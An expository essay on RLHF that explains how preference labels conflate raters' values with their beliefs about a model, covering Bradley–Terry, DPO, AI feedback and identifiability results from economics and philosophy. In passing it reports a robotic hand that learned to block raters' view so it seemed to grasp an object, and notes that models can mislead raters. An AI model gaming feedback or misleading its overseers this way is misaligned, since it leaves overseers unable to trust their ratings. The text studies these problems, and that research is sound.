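# Separating what raters value from what they believe about the model in RLHF

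## What does a rating in RLHF record, and where do the rater's beliefs enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It is one of the steps that turn a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The method became well known in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without a hand-written scoring rule.

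*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, an older idea from economics that an observer can learn what people want by watching what they choose. But the observer also needs to know what people believe. A man who carries an umbrella shows that he dislikes getting wet only if he expected rain, because if he was sure the sky would be clear, he wants the umbrella for something else.

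The same ambiguity arises when people judge a chatbot's replies. Suppose a user asks what year a small town's public library opened. One reply is "It opened in 1911." The other is "I can't verify the opening year; the county archive should have it." A person who prefers the first may like definite answers, or may think 1911 is right.

### From outputs to a trained policy

Developers begin with a model trained on a large body of text and, usually, on example answers. They give it a prompt, such as the question about the library, and sample two or more replies.

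A rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler") then compares the replies. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces ranging from a thumbs-up button to the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which ran from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Even with that scale, the developers reduced each answer to a single bit before training, the preference label, which records only which reply won. Lambert adds that the winning reply need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so a reply that gives the wrong year can win if the other also gives a wrong year and is more clumsily written.

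Raters get different amounts of guidance. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, were several pages long. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) describes the typical task as asking raters which output is better, with limited instructions. In both cases, the label doesn't record the rater's reasons.

Next, developers fit a reward model to the labels. This model, usually a language model with one extra layer, takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. From then on, it scores replies in place of the raters, because no workforce could score the millions of replies used in the last step.

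In that last step the policy, the model under training, writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that score well. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward model, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. Without such a penalty, Casper and colleagues note, language models often end up producing nonsense that happens to score highly. Developers commonly run the whole cycle several times, with fresh labels on the newer model's replies.

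If raters tend to pick "It opened in 1911", the policy will give more bare dates, including for libraries that no rater looked at.

### The Bradley–Terry model and what it assumes

To get from wins and losses to a score, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward lets the reward be any number, positive or negative, and gives

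P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [ exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B) ] = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the logistic function. Equal rewards mean an even split. A gap of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of three points about 95%. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his book, derives the loss by taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping the sign:

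loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

When the reward model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. When it scores the chosen reply two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training makes a much larger correction to the reward model.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) recasts reward modelling as Bayesian inference, with the reward model as the hypothesis and the labels as the evidence. This inference needs a likelihood, meaning an assumed link from what people want to what they pick. Standard RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats the rater as having one number for each reply and picking the reply with the lower number only by chance, less often as the gap widens. That number depends only on the prompt and the reply, so the formula has no variable for who is rating or for what that person thinks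 the model did before it answered.

Casper and colleagues summarize the usual picture of data collection as y = f(H, x, ε), where y is the feedback, H is a human whose desires fit some reward function, x is an example, and ε is noise. The equation has no separate term for the rater's beliefs, so in practice a mistaken belief about the library is treated either as noise or, if enough raters share it, as part of what people want.

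### Direct preference optimisation, AI feedback and the labels people still give

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has spread since Rafailov and colleagues published it in 2023, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step. It uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and passes the difference through the same logistic function used to fit a reward model. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that direct methods like this keep the standard assumptions about preferences. A label based on a rater's mistaken belief therefore still harms the policy, but without passing through a reward model first.

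The other change replaces the human rater with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, this model reads two replies and a written principle, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. Training then proceeds as before. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs roughly a dollar, sometimes more than ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. His *Lecture 7* describes AI feedback as the default. But the judge model still has to decide whether 1911 is correct, so its labels also mix fact and taste.

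Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for establishing ground truth and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. The work has moved towards specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, on platforms that also place doctors and engineers with labs to teach and grade models. Mercor, one such platform, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to The Information, as cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. These figures cover Mercor's whole training-data and evaluation business, and comparisons are only part of that.

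Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from the field that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. Raters' beliefs are a reason to doubt that human labels have little bias. If most raters assume that chatbots look things up, that assumption biases their labels in the same direction, and collecting more labels only makes the biased result look more certain. Some of the research he surveys finds that it works best to send hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. But raters are presumably also most likely to have the facts wrong on hard comparisons.

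### Three kinds of belief

The idea that choices come from belief and desire together is old. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with first quantifying the two jointly, in an essay that appeared in 1931. RLHF's notation has a symbol for desire but not for belief. For a rater comparing the two replies about the library, the omitted beliefs concern at least three different things.

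An **output belief** is what the rater believes about the reply, for instance that 1911 is the right year. Raters often get this wrong. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. The assertive wording of "It opened in 1911" can therefore make the date seem more reliable before anyone has checked it.

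Output beliefs can also be wrong because the rater sees too little. Casper and colleagues cite a robotics case in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching it. The raters wanted a grasp, and they rewarded this movement because they thought it was one.

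A **capability belief** is what the rater thinks the model can do now or will be able to do after training, such as use a search tool or reach a county archive. Dandekar and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the rater's estimate of how the system will act once training is over, and they found in an experiment that changing such beliefs changes people's preferences. The same reply can seem better or worse depending on this belief. For example, "I can't verify the opening year" is sensible if the rater thinks the model has no search tool, but lazy if the rater thinks it has one.

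An **honesty belief** is what the rater thinks the model's statements about its own knowledge and limits show. "I can't verify" might report a real limit, or it might be a stock phrase that the model learned in training to use whether or not it applies. A rater who thinks the model flags doubt whenever there is reason for it will take the lack of a flag in the confident reply as evidence for 1911, but a rater who thinks the model never flags doubt won't. This term is less established than the other two, and much of the related research concerns the effect of confident wording, which also bears on output beliefs.

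A rater's beliefs can affect one another. Someone who thinks the chatbot has a search tool is more likely to believe that the year is right, and may then read the other reply as an evasion. We can't tell from one click which of these beliefs led to the choice.

A rater's values are what she wants from an output given the facts about it. In principle, we can test whether a choice depends on her beliefs by telling her the facts and seeing whether she changes it. Suppose she chose a reply that gives a bare date over one that admits its limits. We then show her a log in which the model ran no search, and a library record that gives a different date, 1923. If she switches to the other reply, her first choice depended on a belief. If she still prefers the bare date because she likes a definite answer even when it is wrong, that preference is a value.

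Ratings also contain random error. A tired rater might click the wrong button but click the right one on another day, even though neither the facts nor her wishes have changed. Collecting many labels cancels out these errors, but not the effects of beliefs that raters share.

However, "noise" covers more than slips. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no preference, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or make one up on the spot from the context. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. People may have only weak opinions about harm, so the effect could well be smaller for a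 question with a checkable answer. Still, a developer who treats everything unexplained as ε cannot assume that it will average out.

### Two raters who want the same thing

Two raters in the library example, Ana and Ben, have identical values. Each assigns 1 to a correct year, −2 to a wrong year, and 0 to an honest "I can't verify." They differ only in what they believe about the chatbot. Ana has used chatbots that search the web and assumes that this one looked the library up, while Ben assumes that it answered from memory.

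| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater thinks happened | The model looked the year up | The model answered from memory |
| Chance that 1911 is right, in the rater's view | 95% | 40% |
| Expected worth of "It opened in 1911" | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (−2) = −0.80 |
| Worth of "I can't verify" | 0 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry chance of picking the date | 70% | 31% |

With these values, anyone who gives 1911 more than a two-in-three chance of being right should prefer the date, and anyone who gives it less should prefer the admission. Ana and Ben stand on opposite sides of that line. A developer who reads their labels as statements of what they want will conclude that Ana likes confidence and Ben likes caution, and both conclusions are false. (A rater with quite different values could also have produced Ben's label, and researchers have proved that choices alone leave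 values underdetermined.)

If we pool the labels from equal numbers of raters like Ana and Ben, the date wins about 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives the two replies almost the same score, even though every rater prefers one of them. Raters who knew whether 1911 was right would all favour the date by one point if it was, and the admission by two points if it wasn't. The reward model's scores reflect neither preference, because its inputs are the question and the text of the replies, and the text does not show whether anyone searched. If all the raters were like Ana, the policy would learn to state years whether or not a search supported them.

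Comparisons can rank two options in the wrong order when raters overlook something. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1 to the rater. The rater values another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merit. The first kind wins most of the comparisons, although the second averages 4 even with the rater's mistaken values.

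### Where the question stood in 2023

The survey by Casper and colleagues, which has 32 authors, is a fair record of the field's progress at the time. It sorts the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which require something other than RLHF. Mistakes that raters make because they are hurried or see only part of the situation are tractable. The fundamental problems include that a model can mislead raters and that raters cannot judge some hard tasks even with full information. Raters' mistaken beliefs about outputs appear in both groups, so the survey's classification doesn't establish whether such beliefs can be corrected in general.

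In its one sentence on beliefs as such, the paper says further work may be valuable on "inferring what beliefs humans are operating under" and then either asking for feedback in a way that allows for people's uncertainty or correcting for their biases. It also calls for reward models that distinguish raters by expertise, confidence and noisiness. Elsewhere it criticizes current techniques for treating differences between raters as noise, although published agreement rates were only 63% to 77%.

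Their appendix proposes a fuller equation for feedback, y = f(v(π, x), H, c), where v is what the rater can see of the model and its output, H is a particular person drawn from a varied population, and c is the context in which that person gives the feedback. This equation improves on the simpler one because it allows for a screen that hides the search log and for differences between raters. But Ana and Ben looked at the same screen and differed in what they inferred from it, and the equation doesn't separate those inferences from their values, since H includes both.

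Some researchers had already modeled beliefs as a separate term. Dandekar and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang for inferring a person's reward function jointly with their beliefs about how the environment works. Later, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposed attributing feedback to what the rater believes the AI did. Ana's rating would then be attributed to the search she believes the AI ran, which may never have happened.

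## Can a rater's values be recovered from choices alone?

Ana and Ben had the same values and chose differently. The opposite also happens: two raters can choose alike although they want different things.

Suppose a chatbot offers either a confident answer or an admission that it doesn't know, and two raters both value the admission at 0. Rater 1 values a true answer at 1 and a false one at −1, and thinks the model is right 80% of the time. Rater 2 values a true answer at 1 and a false one at 1/3, because even a wrong answer gives her something to start from. She thinks the model is right only 40% of the time. Each rater's score for the confident answer is

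score = q · t + (1 − q) · f

where q is the chance, in her view, that the answer is true, t is what a true answer is worth to her, and f is what a false one is worth. For Rater 1 this comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and for Rater 2 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model both pick the confident answer about 65% of the time. More comparisons of the same kind will never separate them, because the labels supply one number and the score has three unknowns in it.

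Researchers could then tell both raters that the model is in fact right 40% of the time and, for another batch from a better model, that it is right 80% of the time.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on her own estimate | 0.6 (picks the answer 65% of the time) | 0.6 (65%) |
| Score when told 40% | −0.2 (45%) | 0.6 (65%) |
| Score when told 80% | 0.6 (65%) | 0.87 (70%) |

Changing the raters' beliefs reveals differences that their choices alone could not. The two announcements also let us solve for each rater's values and original belief. Rater 1's score rises by 0.8 when q rises by 0.4, so the gap between t and f must be 2, and either score then gives t = 1 and f = −1. Her original score of 0.6 implies that she started with q = 0.8. Reliably telling 65% from 45% takes roughly a hundred comparisons from each rater. The method also assumes that the raters believe the announcement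 and that hearing it changes nothing else about them.

Economists faced the same problem when studying people who choose under uncertainty. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski combines two kinds of proposer, one selfish and one fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. The proposer offers exactly half in four of the six combinations, including two of the three with a selfish proposer.

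### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take the problem to its limit. They describe a person by two things. The reward R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward into behaviour, so it contains everything that lies between wanting and doing, including the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses of memory. If π is the person's behaviour, then

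p(R) = π

and an observer who wants to learn the person's values has to split π back into p and R. To set aside any worry about too little data, they assume that the observer already knows π completely and can predict what the person would do in every situation.

Even then, every reward remains possible. For any reward R, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, which completes the proof. If nothing restricts the planner, a full record of Rater 1's clicks is compatible with a love of truth, a dislike of it, or indifference to it.

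Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to a system that has to act on what it infers. Whatever the system does, its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable outcome, is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

Some of the pairs that fit are degenerate, in the sense that they explain nothing:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0).** The rater wants nothing, and her planner produces her clicks anyway.
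- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does, (p_g, R_π).** The reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for every other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wanted every click, mistakes included. Standard reward modelling comes close to this pair, apart from its allowance for random noise.
- **The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward, (−p_g, −R_π).** The reward is −1 for the action she takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She always does what she likes least.

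The same trick works on a sensible explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If a planner p and a reward R fit π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so −p and −R fit equally well, with all the values reversed.

Beliefs can produce this reversal without a perverse planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She holds a full house, and he can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. A rater's scores can be ambiguous in the same way. Someone who values a true answer at −1 and a false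 one at 1, and thinks the model is right 20% of the time, also scores the confident answer 0.6.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether we can reject these explanations as contrived, the way scientists prefer simple theories when many fit the same data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

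Any pair (p, R) that fits must contain the behaviour π, since applying p to R yields π. So no pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs add only a function that is always zero, a short loop that searches for the largest number, or perhaps a minus sign, so they are among the simplest explanations. The twin with reversed values needs only two more minus signs than the original, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a rater wants from its exact opposite.

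The explanation we would accept probably takes a longer program, because it has to state how strongly each bias acts and when, for example why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so much of this information isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the accepted explanation is longer. Their results also depend on the programming language, because the true explanation could be the shortest in a language built for the purpose. But the reversed twin remains even if the conjecture is wrong. In an appendix, they also argue that penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not remove the degenerate pairs.

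### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what is implies what ought to be. More observation only lengthens the record of π, and the degenerate pairs fit the longer record too, so it cannot supply these assumptions.

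This also applies to the announcements in the two-rater example. When Rater 1 hears "40%" and switches away from the confident answer, an observer who makes no assumptions could say she values falsehood and always acts against her wishes. We say she values truth because we assume she believed us and then picked the answer she thought was better.

Economists have worked for decades on which assumptions are enough to recover people's values from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the case where people make a series of choices and an observer wants to recover their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily they discount the future. From how often people choose each action, the observer can infer only differences in long-run value between actions. With two actions in each of ten situations, the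 frequencies supply 10 numbers, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns. The same difficulty arises when people rate long tasks, if a rater adds the value she expects from the remaining steps to the value of those she has seen (a bootstrapped return).

A common assumption is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. Applied to raters, it rules out the mistaken beliefs at issue, such as Rater 1's belief of 80% when the truth is 40%. Manski finds the assumption implausible in general, because ordinary people forming expectations face the same inference problems as the economists who study them, and economists often disagree.

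Observers can instead fix the value of one option in each situation, as in the example, where the admission was set at 0. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous" because, if the fixed value is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be wrong too. A rater who puts the admission at −0.6 and the confident answer at 0 also picks the answer 65% of the time. She dislikes admissions and places no value on the answer, and this difference would matter once a third kind of reply became available.

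An observer who knows the reward may be able to infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players. It is safe to assume that the players want to win the game, so with some restrictions on the form of their beliefs, an observer can infer from the direction of their serves how they think each direction affects their chances.

Observers can also vary the circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that a person's choices in two environments that work differently enough determine her rewards up to a constant. The announcements of 40% and 80% create two such environments, provided the rater knows which one she is in.

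An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that choice frequencies can identify both preferences and subjective expectations, even when the expectations are wrong, and they apply their method to women's decisions about paid work. The method assumes that people make the best choices they can given their expectations. This assumption excludes the arbitrary planners that Armstrong and Mindermann allow, so the two results are consistent.

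Recovering values from choices also depends on assumptions about noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning which actions are best. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, the behaviour reveals the best action in each situation but nothing about how the others rank. If the observer also assumes that the learner is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the odds of an action grow exponentially with its value, guarantees about the rewards themselves become possible. Bradley–Terry is the same assumption for two options. So when a reward model scores one reply 0.6 above another rather than 3, the size of that gap comes from an assumption about how people err.

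### Savage's theorem and utility that depends on the state

Another approach is to find the beliefs first. If a rater's bets revealed q, we would have one unknown fewer. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its classic form. He considered a person who ranks acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies his postulates, there is a utility function u and exactly one probability measure P such that the person ranks act f at least as high as act g when, and only when,

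E[ u(f(s)) ] ≥ E[ u(g(s)) ]

with the averages taken over states s according to P. Desire is all in u and belief is all in P. That looks like the separation RLHF lacks.

However, Savage's utility function u depends only on the consequence, not on the state in which it occurs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith thinks the chances are even, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A bet that pays x dollars if she lives is worth 0.5x to him, and one that pays x dollars if she dies is worth 0.25x. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to him will conclude that he thinks she has a two-in-three chance of living. In another version, Mr.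 Smith would care about nothing after her death, and the observer will conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates in both versions.

Bets reveal only the product of a state's probability and the utility of money in that state. We can double the probability of one state relative to the others, halve the utility there, and leave every choice unchanged. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that infinitely many probability measures fit the same preferences, and that nobody can test whether Savage's matches the person's actual beliefs. A comparison between two replies reveals even less, because it gives only the sum of these products, q · t + (1 − q) · f, where q is the probability of one state and t and f are the utilities in the two states.

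Savage replied that the consequences needed a fuller description, such as "$50 and she has died". Baccelli objects that this brings in impossible acts, including one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. He also discusses an alternative by Karni and Schmeidler, in which people rank imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, so their own beliefs don't affect the ranking. This works in most of the cases. But it requires Mr. Smith to rank a world in which his wife lived against one in which she died, and no experimenter can offer him that choice. Baccelli concludes that choices alone cannot identify beliefs. Observers need some other evidence of preference, or they can ask people directly what they believe, though that has its own difficulties.

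This problem is probably not very serious for many of the raters' output beliefs. Ten dollars is worth the same to Ana whether the library opened in 1911 or in 1923, so a side bet on the date would measure her belief fairly well. A bet on whether a drug she takes is dangerous would be less reliable. Capability beliefs about the trained model raise another problem, because the raters' own labels help determine how it will behave. In Baccelli's example, an archer can win a bet by missing the target, so his willingness to take the bet is poor evidence of how well he thinks he shoots.

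### Inferring preferences and false beliefs together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, accept that the observer must assume something about the planner, and ask how much can then be learned. Their planner has a fixed form with adjustable parts: the person's utilities, a possibly false belief about the world, some random noise, and perhaps a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. For each combination, the model computes how likely such a person would be to act as observed, then uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every combination of values and beliefs.

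One experiment modeled people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. In one case, a man takes a long route, passes a closed noodle shop, and eats at a vegetarian café. He may have gone the long way to avoid walking past a tempting donut shop, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The inference model therefore estimates his preferences and beliefs together. If he firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, he probably likes noodles a good deal. If he didn't believe it, his route gives no evidence about whether he likes noodles. Similarly, an estimate of how much a rater values confident answers should be stated separately for the case where she thinks the language model is usually right and the case where she doesn't.

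Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks in their own words, 40 for the noodle-shop case and 31 for a similar one. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's three highest-rated, and false beliefs ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 50 people watched someone choose donuts twice and the café once. Under the model, the probability that this person nevertheless preferred the café was 59%, and 54% of the participants thought so too, though the margin of error includes 50%.

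These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that the inferences are correct, because the walkers were drawings on a grid and nobody knew their true values. Armstrong and Mindermann take this kind of agreement to show that people share normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues themselves say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

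### How much of this applies to ordinary raters

Developers don't need to worry that raters secretly want wrong answers but fail to choose them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few modest assumptions will help a great deal. It seems safe to assume that raters usually try to pick the reply they would like better, given what they think is true. This assumption rules out raters who are indifferent and raters who always act against their own wishes.

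It doesn't rule out Rater 1 or Rater 2. Both try to pick the better reply, both weigh the odds correctly given their own beliefs, and neither has strange beliefs or tastes. The ambiguity that matters for RLHF is therefore the smaller one that Manski described, which doesn't depend on any proof about arbitrary planners.

Raters' errors are also partly known, and developers can learn more about them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that first record how people behave on tasks where the reward is known, then use what this reveals on tasks where it isn't. Reddy and colleagues, for example, inferred people's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds to their actions. A developer could pay raters for picking the correct date on questions with a verified answer, and use their mistakes to learn what they tend to believe. Schwarzer and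 colleagues note that such methods need people to behave the same way on both sets of tasks. Raters may well err differently on questions that nobody can check, where no answer key can replace their judgement.

A wrong correction can also do harm. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward. Hong and colleagues found that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, tiny errors in the behaviour model can produce enormous errors in the inferred reward. Two-way comparisons of text are a different setting, so this finding is a reason for care but doesn't show that the errors would be as large there.

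Skalse and Abate reach a more favourable conclusion about the standard assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. Even when the assumption is false, using it still leads to the right behaviour, provided that people choose the best action more often than any other. Scattered mistakes will often not violate this condition, but a shared false belief can. For example, Rater 1 picks the confident answer in 65% of comparisons, but she would prefer the admission if she knew that the model was right only 40% of the time.

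## Should a rater take into account what the model is able to do?

Correcting Rater 1's estimate of what the model can do would change her choice, but should she use such an estimate at all? She could instead judge each answer on its merits and let training show what the model can do. Researchers have mostly studied this question in multi-step tasks, such as driving or crossing a maze, where the rater sees part of what a system does and has to imagine the rest.

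### Four accounts of how people compare partial courses of action

In these tasks raters compare partial trajectories, which are sequences s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, where sₜ is the state at step t (such as a car's position) and aₜ is the system's action in that state. Each account below scores each partial trajectory, then applies the same logistic function as Bradley–Terry to the difference between two scores.

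The scores use three more quantities. The value V(s) is the total reward expected from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the system takes action a in s and then carries on. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse a is than what the system would otherwise do in s. An asterisk means the system acts optimally from then on.

| Account | Score, summed over the steps shown | What the rater imagines happening next |
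|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | Nothing |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ) | Perfect play |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | Whatever she believes, true or false |
| Belief-based | Σ A^π_belief(sₜ, aₜ) | The behaviour she expects from the trained system |

Christiano and colleagues popularised partial return in 2017. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed, so the rater penalises each step for falling short of the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed the bootstrapped return in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Dandekar and colleagues proposed the belief-based account, which replaces the perfect policy in the regret formula with π_belief, the policy the rater imagines. Their formulas also multiply the term for step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count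 for less.

Partial return is an implausible description of people's preferences. Someone who cares only about winning at chess will prefer a sequence of moves that captures the queen, because she expects it to lead to a win. A learner that assumes partial return will infer that she values capturing queens for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy point out that Christiano and colleagues had already seen something similar, since the rewards they learned from human comparisons included rewards that people only anticipated.

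The bootstrapped and belief-based accounts are closer than they look. If each action leads to one certain next state, and we ignore discounting, then A(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Adding these up over the trajectory cancels every value in the middle and leaves

Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) − V(s₀)

When both trajectories start in the same state, V(s₀) is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The two accounts then predict identical choices, provided that V is the value of the policy the rater imagines. So the two papers describe how raters choose in roughly the same way, but differ on what to do with the choices.

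### A false belief that looks like a goal

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the danger with a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. In a simpler version, the grid is a single row of eight cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 8. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10. Route A goes one step left, to cell 1, and Route B goes two steps right, to cell 4. One rater knows that the row ends in walls, but another wrongly thinks that it wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 1 would reappear in cell 8.

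| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either rater | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, rater who believes in walls | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Bootstrapped return, rater who believes in wrapping | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Cumulative advantage, rater who believes in walls | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, rater who believes in wrapping | 0 | −4 |

Both raters want the treasure quickly, but the one who believes in wrapping chooses A and the other chooses B. (Partial return predicts A for both of them, because A is shorter.)

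Suppose a learner has the correct map and many choices from the rater who believes in wrapping. If it assumes cumulative advantage, it also assumes that she has the correct map. It can then explain her choices only by placing a large reward at the left end of the row, and a robot that pursues this reward will walk into the wall. A learner that assumes partial return makes much the same mistake, since it can account for her expectations only by changing the reward. A learner that assumes the bootstrapped return fits r and V separately, so it can give cell 1 the high value she believes it has and still keep the reward at the treasure she wants.

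The belief-based account describes the rater's choice well enough if we extend it to include her beliefs about the map as well as the robot. But Dandekar and colleagues train a policy directly from preferred actions, with no separate reward. A robot trained that way on her choices would also walk into the wall.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general, given two axioms. The first, about what the person ultimately wants, is that some reward function expresses her preferences between lotteries over infinite futures. She prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected total reward is higher, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

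The second axiom ties those preferences to the comparisons she makes. It assumes that she expects the future to unfold according to a single policy π and transition probabilities P, so each partial trajectory leads to a lottery over futures. She prefers partial trajectory h to h′ exactly when she prefers the lottery that starts with h to the one that starts with h′. Neither π nor P has to be correct, but under them the share of time the system spends in each state in the long run must not depend on where it starts.

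The Alignment Theorem then has two parts:

1. Some pair (r, V) expresses her preferences between partial trajectories through the bootstrapped return.
2. If a pair (r, V) expresses those preferences, then r on its own expresses her preferences between infinite futures.

The proof subtracts from every reward the average reward per step in the future the rater imagines. The remaining rewards add up to a finite total, which splits into the rewards in the steps shown and a value for the final state. Her beliefs affect the average, but the average is the same for all states, so subtracting it never changes which future she prefers. The proof then compares trajectories that end in the same state, so the final-state values cancel and only the rewards in the steps shown remain. This shows that any two reward functions that fit her choices differ only in scale and by an added constant.

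This is consistent with the impossibility results for choices in general. The second axiom rules out a rater who chooses against her own wishes. Under the theorem's assumptions, the observer also has much more information than ordinary choices provide, because the rater judges outcomes she can see. Marklund and Van Roy assume that her reward depends on states visible in the trajectory, so the theorem separates her goals from her beliefs about what comes next, including capability beliefs. It doesn't help when a rater misperceives what the system has already done.

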